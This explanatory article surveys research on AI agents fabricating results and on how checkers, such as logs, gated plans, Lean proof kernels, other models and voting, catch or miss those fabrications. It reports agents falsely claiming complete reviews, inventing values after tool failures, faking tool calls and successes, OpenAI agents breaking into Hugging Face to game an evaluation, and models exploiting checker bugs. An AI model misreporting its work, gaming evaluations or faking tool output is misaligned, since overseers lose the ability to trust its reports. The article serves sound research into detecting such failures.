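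That measurement uses no model, but deciding whether an agent's prose description of its coverage is misleading takes judgement, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 for this step. They gave it the agent's report and the lists of read and unread files, but not the log. It classified 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews as explicitly claiming to be complete, 213 as not mentioning the gap and 152 as disclosing it. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups as misleading, which gives a rate of 80.4%. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

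When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% when they read something from every file. They missed even more, 77%, when they said a review was incomplete, but readers then knew some of the work remained.

Training hasn't solved the problem so far. OpenAI had earlier trained a model to admit failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Agents read more files when they were required to delegate parts of the job to subagents, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose it 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

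The researchers made these five scenarios deliberately demanding and refined them by testing them on Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The method is more widely useful. The researchers needed a model only to interpret the agents' wording, and a company could avoid that step by having software attach a list of unread files to every review.

A log can show whether an agent read a file, but not how carefully. In 17.8% of the reviews where the agent read at least part of every file, it read less than half of the lines. Even when all the evidence for a defect had appeared in an agent's tool results, the agent failed to report the defect 17% of the time.

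The agent must also be unable to alter the log, or the log is no better as evidence than the agent's own report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

Some claims need interpretation even when the log is complete. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had agents try to reproduce the main results of 100 machine-learning papers. An agent that reports the right accuracy may have measured it on the wrong data or copied it from the paper. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 trace every reported number to the run that produced it and, where the records left doubt, recompute it from saved outputs. It confirmed 73 of 400 attempts. Its verdicts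 agreed with those of human graders, who hadn't seen its scores, at an F1 of 0.82, which still leaves a fair amount of disagreement.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

An agent can also run a command, get nothing useful back and report a result anyway. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, that it could get only by calling a tool. The tool always failed, either by returning an error or by returning a response marked "ok" in which the value was missing, out of date, redacted or garbled.

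The main analysis covers 688 questions of a kind the tool was supposed to answer. Gemini responded dishonestly to 97 of them (14.10%). In 96 cases it gave a value that the tool's response didn't support, and in the other it invented a reason for refusing.

The rate of dishonesty depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. Gemini was never dishonest when the response was marked as an error, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the response was marked "ok" and the value was redacted.

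The researchers then told Gemini to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell to 0.87%, or 6 of 688. When the researchers instead told Gemini to verify the tool's result, the rate fell only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to giving an answer.

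An ordinary program can read the status line and withhold any answer marked FAILED. It should also withhold answers with no status line, since nearly half of those were fabrications. But the status is the model's own claim, and the program can't check whether an OK is justified. The tool never worked in this experiment, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The experiment tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

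Catching the failure before the model sees it would be safer. Ordinary software can test whether a balance is a number and replace a garbled response with an error message. Sethi and colleagues suggest this as future work, and their results imply it would prevent many of the fabrications. An out-of-date balance would be harder to catch unless it came with a date.

Software can also block some answers that are falsely presented as tool output. In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) built an assistant for metal 3D printing on Claude Opus 4.5. When they took its tools away, the model invented tool calls or results in 80% of runs. A filter on the user's machine blocked every invented tool call and none of 29 legitimate answers. It was less effective against unsupported predictions that the model made under a neutral prompt.

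### Requiring a passed check before "done"

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that doesn't let an agent declare a task finished on its own. A model first turns the user's goal into a plan with ordered steps. Each step has a gate, a command that a computer can run and that either passes or fails. If the step is to write a program, for example, the gate might run the program on a sample input and compare the output with the right answer.

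A scheduler then starts a new session of the agent at regular intervals. In each session, the agent reads the plan and the progress so far from a file, does one piece of work and runs the gate for the current step. If the gate passes, the system moves to the next step. If it fails, the agent can retry up to a fixed number of times, after which the system records an "honest stall", meaning it stopped without claiming success. The system marks the task as done only when every gate has run and passed.

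Deng proves that, under three assumptions, this system never marks an unfinished task as done. Let *G* be the condition that the user's goal has been met, and *g*ₛ the condition that the gate for step *s* is supposed to test.

- **Gate soundness:** if the gate for step *s* passes, *g*ₛ is true.
- **Floor enforcement:** the system can reach "done" only through gates that have actually run and passed.
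- **Plan coverage:** if *g*ₛ is true for every step on the way to "done", *G* is true.

The proof assumes the system has marked a task as done. Floor enforcement means that every gate on the way ran and passed. It follows from gate soundness that the condition for each step is true, and from plan coverage that *G* is true. A gate that wrongly fails doesn't break the guarantee, because it can only cause a stall.

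The difficulty is in the assumptions. Programmers can establish floor enforcement by inspecting and testing the system's code. Deng treats gate soundness as a property of the code too, which seems too generous. Suppose a step requires a function to reject every unsafe file path, but its gate tests only one path. The gate can then pass when the condition is false. Redefining the condition as "rejects this one path" would make the gate sound, but the plan would no longer cover the goal, so the weak test would still allow a false success.

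Something similar happened in an early trial with a weak model. One goal was to create a file called hello.py and a test for it, but the model's plan specified hellopy.py and no test. Another goal was a calculator that rejects malicious input, but the plan specified a function that adds two numbers. The agent passed every gate in these plans, and the system marked the tasks as done. The trial's three genuine fabrications all came from faulty plans.

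Deng therefore added an audit of the plan before work starts. A short script checks that the plan mentions every Python file named in the goal, as well as tests and the rejection of bad input if the goal mentions them. If the plan passes, a model compares it with the goal to look for omissions that a word search would miss.

### What the gates gained and lost

The main experiment compared Goal-Autopilot with two other ways of running an agent. In Reflexion, the agent reflects on failed attempts and tries again. StateFlow, like Goal-Autopilot, takes the agent through a series of steps, but it doesn't require the agent to pass a gate before reaching "done". Three models each attempted 70 programming tasks five times under each system, for 3,150 runs in total. Separate tests that the agents never saw determined whether the work was correct.

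| Outcome of 1,050 runs | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success, correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported success, wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct, but did not report success | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stopped without success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Fabrication rate (all runs) | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| Wrong, as a share of reported successes | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(Deng's table gives 85 correct successes for Goal-Autopilot, but only 80 fits the paper's percentages and the total.)

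The last row would matter most to a user who receives a report of success. About one in nine of Goal-Autopilot's reports was false, which is much better than nearly half but still too many to trust the reports without another check.

The gates made little difference on easy tasks. In a pilot with four simple tasks and a strong model, neither Goal-Autopilot nor an ordinary agent fabricated a success. Twenty tasks in the main experiment were small functions with traps for careless programmers. On these, the fabrication rates were 1.7% for Goal-Autopilot, 2.7% for Reflexion and 3.3% for StateFlow, differences that could easily be due to chance.

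The other 50 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source software. StateFlow falsely reported success in 253 of 750 runs on these tasks, and Goal-Autopilot in only 5. But Goal-Autopilot solved none of the tasks within the ten-minute limit, so every success it reported was false.

The plan audit stopped most of those runs before the agent had done any work. Across all the tasks, it caused 866 of Goal-Autopilot's 928 stalls this way, so it must have blocked at least 683 of the 750 runs on SWE-bench Lite. Deng credits the gates with the improvement over StateFlow. But a system that refused every task would have a fabrication rate of zero, and StateFlow had no plan audit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from the effect of the audit.

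Stopping also wastes finished work. In the four-task pilot, Goal-Autopilot wrote four correct programs but ran out of time before the final gate on two of them, so it didn't report them as done. In a later pilot, the plan audit blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct programs. If a stalled task goes to a person or a stronger model, the result is mostly delay. A false success might go straight into a product, so stopping could still be worthwhile for unattended work.

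Deng attributes the ten remaining fabrications to plans whose gates didn't cover the goal. All ten came from the strongest of the three models. Deng says this is because the weaker models couldn't write code plausible enough to pass. A plan can contain all the right words and still test the wrong thing, which only the audit's model can catch.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody chose to try. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of it, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

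This makes it easy to catch fabrications in proofs that would be hard to catch in prose. If a model cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean reports an unknown name. If it cites a real theorem that doesn't justify the step, Lean rejects the step, so nobody has to judge what the source supports. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them and makes the model try again.

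People can then rely on proofs that they would struggle to read. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and its Lean version about 73,000 lines. OpenAI published a Lean version too. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's Lean version passed three independently written checkers, so all three would have had to miss any invalid step.

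Using several checkers is sensible because a checker can have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that models can exploit bugs in the software around Lean's kernel to make a proof appear to pass when the kernel hasn't properly checked it. *Keel* (2026) examines a different checker that runs inside the core of the Linux operating system. In that checker's own evaluation files, 7.2% of proof steps went unchecked. The researchers also found a rule that could produce a false equation, from which a proof can reach any conclusion. They built a 13-step certificate around that equation, and in their tests the checker accepted forged certificates. Their formally verified replacement rejected them.

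Even a verified checker can fail if the verification leaves out part of the real system. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for automatic changes to programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. A Lean theorem showed that the method was sound for an abstract model of Scratch, but an audit of the working checker found that it accepted eight kinds of harmful change. One deleted an unused costume, which renumbered the costumes after it and would have changed a number that another character displayed on screen. After repairs, the checker made no such mistakes on 4,278 test variants.

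A proof also depends on its assumptions. Lean lets users add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is advertised as a machine-verified proof of P ≠ NP, but it adds two axioms. Its developer describes both as classical results with published proofs. If either is false as written in Lean, the kernel could accept a proof of anything. Lean can automatically list the axioms behind a theorem, but someone still has to judge whether they are true.

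### Is it the right statement?

If the kernel has accepted a proof and the axioms are sound, the main remaining question is whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The formal statement is a specification, which describes what an output is supposed to satisfy. The kernel checks the proof only against that specification. Anthropic's documentation for its VP ≠ VNP proof makes the same distinction, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

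VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Roughly, the theorem states that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. To write this in Lean, somebody has to define a calculation, its length and the permanent. If the definition of a calculation accidentally left out multiplication, the theorem would be trivial, because additions alone can't produce the products in a permanent, but the kernel would still accept the proof.

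To rule out such mistakes, a reader has to study the definitions and the final statement, but can skip the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, anyone checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages, though they would also need to read the definitions. OpenAI listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", so models had apparently done at least some of this checking too. Lean's public leaderboard also separates checking statements from checking proofs. New problems are reviewed carefully, and solutions are verified automatically.

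Publishing a formal statement also makes it harder to exaggerate a result. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on a press call before releasing the paper and a Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published claim was narrower than the announced one.

Software specifications are often harder to write, because a program has to do many things right. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. An earlier project needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4. One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

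That is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary testing gives, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads or wrong answers. For example, a compression library might never crash but always return an empty file. Goal-Autopilot had the same problem when the agent passed every gate in a plan for the wrong file.

Some specifications are impossible to satisfy. According to *Vero* (2026), which presents a benchmark for formally verified software, such errors can survive both compilation and expert review and be found only when an agent tries to write a proof. The benchmark therefore lets agents submit a formal proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Software can check these proofs too, but they don't reveal specifications that require too little.

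### Checking the translation by machine

The usual way to automate the comparison is to ask a model whether the Lean statement means the same as the original. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) does this in two ways. One model compares the two statements directly. Another translates the Lean version back into English without seeing the code comments, and a judge compares the translation with the original.

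They then add two mechanical checks. A numerical check turns the Lean statement into ordinary calculations and tries sample values to see whether any make it false. A vacuity check looks for theorems that are true only because they have no real content. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict one another.

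The vacuity check caught an error that all the other methods in the comparison missed. The original theorem was about the points where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero, listed in order of absolute value. The Lean version assumed that the list contained all such points in one quadrant of the complex plane, in increasing order of their real parts. No such list can exist, because the function has zeros whose positive real parts are arbitrarily close to 0, so none of them is the smallest. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepted a proof that established nothing about the function.

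Mei and Douglas tested their combined method on three sets of translated statements. The published counts give these miss and false-alarm rates:

| Test set | Miss rate, GPT-5.5 alone | Miss rate, combined | False alarms, GPT-5.5 alone | False alarms, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 9.7% | 1.7% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | 9.4% | 2.8% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
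| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 12.7% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined method misses far fewer errors but flags many more statements that the test sets label as correct. Some of those labels are wrong. In Beyond Compilation, experts reviewed the roughly 94 flagged statements that were labeled correct and found real defects in 61.

The lower miss rates aren't due entirely to the mechanical checks, because the combined method also uses models more thoroughly. On ProofNet, the mechanical checks flagged only 5 statements that the models hadn't. On Beyond Compilation, they flagged 44 such statements, mostly through the numerical check. The numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset listed as correct, and all 41 were defective.

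Many of those defects were in the original mathematics. One statement asserted a bound for a whole class of functions. The bound fails for the function e^*z*, because it would require a constant *C* such that |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|² for every small *z*. Such a *C* would have to be at least 1/|*z*|, which grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The Lean version was a faithful translation of the false claim, and every model-based judge accepted it.

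Nobody could have completed a valid proof of that statement, so the kernel would eventually have exposed the problem. For a finished proof, the greater danger is a statement that is true but weaker than the intended one. The vacuity check catches the extreme case, where the theorem has no content. But a Lean theorem that covers a narrower range of numbers than the original can pass both mechanical checks, and Mei and Douglas report that this is a common error. A model or a person still has to compare the two statements to catch it.

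## What makes a checker independent of the model it checks?

Lean's kernel checks proofs by rules that have nothing to do with how language models write, so it rejects an invalid proof however well written it is. But a model that compares a Lean statement with the original English may misread a sentence in the same way as the model that translated it, and then it will accept the mistake.

A checker is independent of a generator if the two don't tend to make errors on the same claims. Using a different program, even one from a different company, doesn't guarantee this. Software engineers learned this forty years ago with programs written by people.

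### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes have several teams write the same program from the same specification. The computer runs every version and uses the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, relies on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both fail on only one input in a million.

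*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

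Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

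In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used the same specification, the same kind of screening test and a million inputs. Five agent systems, running various models and writing in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the screening. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

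Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the programs came from different agent systems.

Most of these failures came from the same geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, it is far larger than necessary. Agents from different companies made this mistake, so a program written by one company's agent could easily have confirmed a wrong answer from another's.

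### Hard inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a mathematical model of coincident errors. Its central idea is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a model that writes software and a checker that looks for flaws in it. The mathematics applies equally well to fabrications.

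For each input *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the generator makes an error, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. If the two failures are independent for any particular input, an error escapes with probability *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*). The overall escape probability is the average of this product over all inputs, written E[*bt*].

The covariance of *b* and *t* measures whether they tend to be high on the same inputs. It is defined as

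Cov(*b*, *t*) = E[(*b* − E[*b*])(*t* − E[*t*])] = E[*bt*] − E[*b*]E[*t*].

Rearranging gives

escape probability = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The rate of undetected errors equals the generator's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates across inputs. Multiplying the averages alone is correct only if the covariance is zero. If the checker is weakest on the inputs where the generator makes most of its errors, the covariance is positive and more errors go undetected.

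Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, with these rates:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's error rate | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Checker's miss rate | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Inputs with an escaped error | 0.05% | 18% | 1.85% |

Multiplying the two averages, 3.9% and 10.5%, gives 0.41%. The true figure is 1.85%, and the difference of 1.44 percentage points is the covariance. Nearly all the escaped errors come from the hard inputs.

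Ghanem divides the actual escape probability by the one that independence would give, and calls the result the coincident-failure ratio:

ratio = E[*bt*] / (E[*b*]E[*t*]).

The ratio here is 4.5. A ratio of 1 means the generator and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together.

The ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the generator's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently planted errors. In the example, a developer who planted errors evenly across the inputs would measure a miss rate of 10.5%, but in use the checker would miss 47% of the generator's errors (1.85% divided by 3.9%).

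The ratio can also be below 1. A checker that missed 11% of errors on easy inputs and 6% on hard ones would have the same average miss rate of 10.5%. But errors would escape on only 0.28% of inputs, and the ratio would be about 0.7.

A checker with a low ratio can still miss many errors. One that misses 60% of errors on every kind of input has a ratio of 1, yet it lets through errors on 2.3% of inputs, which is worse than the correlated checker in the table. The miss rate on the generator's own errors is what matters to a user, and the ratio shows how far a test with planted errors would underestimate that rate. Ghanem's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the ratio for any real pair of models.

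### Asking the same checker again

One way to catch more errors with a checker that misses 30% of them is to run it five times and accept only the claims that pass every time. If the runs were independent, 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the errors would get through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why the real figure is likely to be much higher.

Suppose a checker runs three times on 1,000 false claims, and each run sees only the claims that the previous one let through. The checker misses 10% of the 750 easier claims and 90% of the other 250, which are more convincing. The first check lets through 75 easier claims and 225 convincing ones, or 300 in all, which is the expected 30%. Three-quarters of the claims that reach the second check are therefore convincing ones, and it lets through about 210 of the 300, a miss rate of 70%. The third check misses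 87% of what is left. The miss rate rises even though the checker is no worse than before, because its earlier runs removed most of the errors it was good at catching.

In Han's formula, α is the probability that the checker accepts a particular false claim on one run, and *p*₀ is the share of claims that are true to begin with. If the checker never rejects a true claim, the share of true claims among those that pass *k* checks is

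*r*ₖ = *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)E[α*ᵏ*]).

If α is 0.3 for every false claim, E[α*ᵏ*] is just 0.3*ᵏ*, which shrinks very quickly. If α varies from claim to claim, the average shrinks more slowly because the claims with a high α dominate it. Han calculates an example in which half the claims are true, the average α is 0.3, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same false claim is also 0.3:

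| Number of checks | True share if checks are independent | True share if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted claims are false, about twenty times as many as there would be if the checks were independent. The correlation of 0.3 is assumed, not measured from any particular model, so the table shows only how large the effect could be.

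A blind spot is worse, because the checker accepts those errors every time. If a share *s* of false claims falls in the blind spot, E[α*ᵏ*] can never drop below *s*. However many checks one runs, the true share can't exceed

*p*₀ / (*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*s*).

If half the claims are false and a tenth of those are in the blind spot, at most 90.9% of accepted claims can be true, however many checks are run. If only 5% of the claims are false, the limit is 99.5%, so about one accepted claim in 200 is still a fabrication.

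Real checkers also reject true claims, and each additional check rejects more of them. If some fabrications pass every time but every true claim has at least a small chance of rejection on each check, enough checks will leave only fabrications. Han gives a less extreme example in which a single check accepts true claims 2.2 times as often as false ones. In that example, a few checks raise the share of accepted claims that are true, but as more are added, that share eventually falls towards zero.

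### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than average, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

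Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people's wrong answers would presumably cluster too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will also appear to share an error. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how far models share flaws peculiar to language models.

A checker that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to accept it, whatever the reason for the overlap. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company.

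Panels of models have the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel did no better than its best single member, and when all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

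Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a different panel of ten models was worth 3.5.

Knowing which companies made two models is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 when they were asked to reason step by step before answering.

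Independence may also become harder to find as models improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught a smaller share of the wrong answers when the generator was stronger. Replacing a small checker with a much stronger one also made little difference when the generator was strong. Those models, like most that Kim and colleagues tested, are now old, so it is uncertain whether either trend has continued.

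### Models checking their own answers

A model that checks its own work seems likely to have the highest ratio. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by asking them questions about medical images, then having each judge its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

A checker that accepts nearly everything would also accept most of its own errors, even if it didn't favour them. To separate leniency from favouritism, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without showing it which model had written each one. They then adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. At those odds, a model that accepted half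 of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, so the models weren't just deferring to an answer they could see. Repeated self-correction rarely helped. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the model's approval, and at most 6% were right.

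The 71% figure doesn't apply to checking in general, because the models were small and, in a separate comparison, checkers accepted far more wrong answers about medical images than about everyday ones. The checkers' preference for their own errors matters more, because differences in difficulty don't explain it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on text problems and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family than the generator, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. The more closely a checker's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, perhaps because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in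 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family.

Checking helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A completed Sudoku, for example, can be checked by looking for repeated digits. Checking a recalled fact offers no such shortcut. A model that never learned a minor official's birthday can't recognise a wrong one, and a second model with much the same training data probably can't either. Many fabrications are of this kind, and a checker that relies on its own memory is least useful for catching them.

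### Starting a new session or changing the model

Ghanem lists what a generator and a checker can have in common: their training data, the model they descend from, how a company tuned them, their tools and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Each way of making a checker more independent changes only some of these. Of the four ways in common use, a new session has the weakest support and a deterministic check has the strongest, with a different model and different evidence in between.

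A new session, or fresh context, removes the conversation in which the model produced its answer. Han cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when the errors came from outside. This suggests that a model may review its work better when the work isn't presented as its own.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found almost no benefit from having a model review its work in a new session. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, using 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written, each with five planted errors. Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jin and colleagues found strong self-preference even in new sessions.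 Starting a new session takes little effort, so it is still worth doing, but there is little reason to count the result as an independent check.

The evidence is stronger for using a different model. In Song's experiment, two Claude reviews in separate new sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one Claude review and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The two models evidently caught somewhat different errors.

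However, the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it differed from the generator or because it was a better reviewer. The mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash also differed from the generator, but it did no better than Claude. Song also excluded one run of Claude reviews over a problem in the records. Most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them, which left doubt about whether a model had produced them.

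The experiment could also make a second model look less useful than it is, because Claude hadn't made the planted errors itself. The results show how well each reviewer finds errors in general, not whether Claude overlooks its own. If Claude tends to miss its own errors, as Jin and colleagues' results suggest, replacing it with another reviewer might help more in practice than it did in the experiment.

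*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that models made naturally. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt.

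### Changing the evidence or using fixed rules

A checker with different evidence doesn't have to judge from memory alone. Changing the evidence seems to have larger effects than changing the model, but more studies have tested different models, so the ranking is debatable. DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents, accepted about a third as many false claims as GPT-Researcher, although both ran on GPT-4.1. However, DeepFact-Eval also rejected more true claims, and the programs differed in other ways.

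Evidence helps only if the checker uses it. Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from the same dataset and ran the check again. Of the answers the models had accepted before, they still accepted 66% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones. So in most cases the verdict didn't depend on details of the particular image.

A narrower question worked better. The researchers had the model answer afresh and, where the new answer differed from the original, name a visible detail that would settle which was right. A new session recorded that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The same model did every step, so the gain came from how it examined the evidence. A citation checker could presumably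 do something similar by looking up the figure a report gives for a certain year before seeing the figure in the claim.

A deterministic check has the strongest claim to independence, within the errors it covers. A catalogue search won't match an invented title just because the title suits the subject, and a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, however reasonable it looks. Ghanem argues that the weakness of such tools is their limited coverage, not a lack of independence. A program that looks for memory errors will find them no matter which model wrote the code, but it won't detect that the code lets the wrong people read a file.

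Even fixed rules can repeat the generator's mistakes if the generator supplies what they check against. A model that misinterprets a task can write the same error into both the program and its tests, and the program will then pass. Goal-Autopilot's remaining false successes arose similarly, from plans the model had written for itself. A catalogue can also contain an invented book if enough published papers have cited it. A check is independent only if the specification comes from a source other than the generator and the generator cannot alter the records.

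### What a partly independent checker is worth

A checker can be useful without being fully independent. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the generator made errors on 3.9% of inputs and the checker reduced this to 1.85%. A fully independent checker would have reduced it to 0.41%, but this one still removed more than half of the errors. Han's five correlated checks reduce the share of false claims from 50% to 4.7%.

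Ron and colleagues also found that voting helped, even though their programs shared many failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. One bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average, which would be about 173 without it. Voting therefore did more to protect against one bad program than to correct the mistakes that most of the programs shared. That protection is still valuable when you don't know which program is bad.

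Automated systems can also find a large share of the errors in a difficult search. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which systems working without human help found 54 of 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Finding planted flaws doesn't show how well a system would find its own mistakes, but the systems also found 18 real flaws that were previously unknown.

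People aren't fully independent checkers either. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models.

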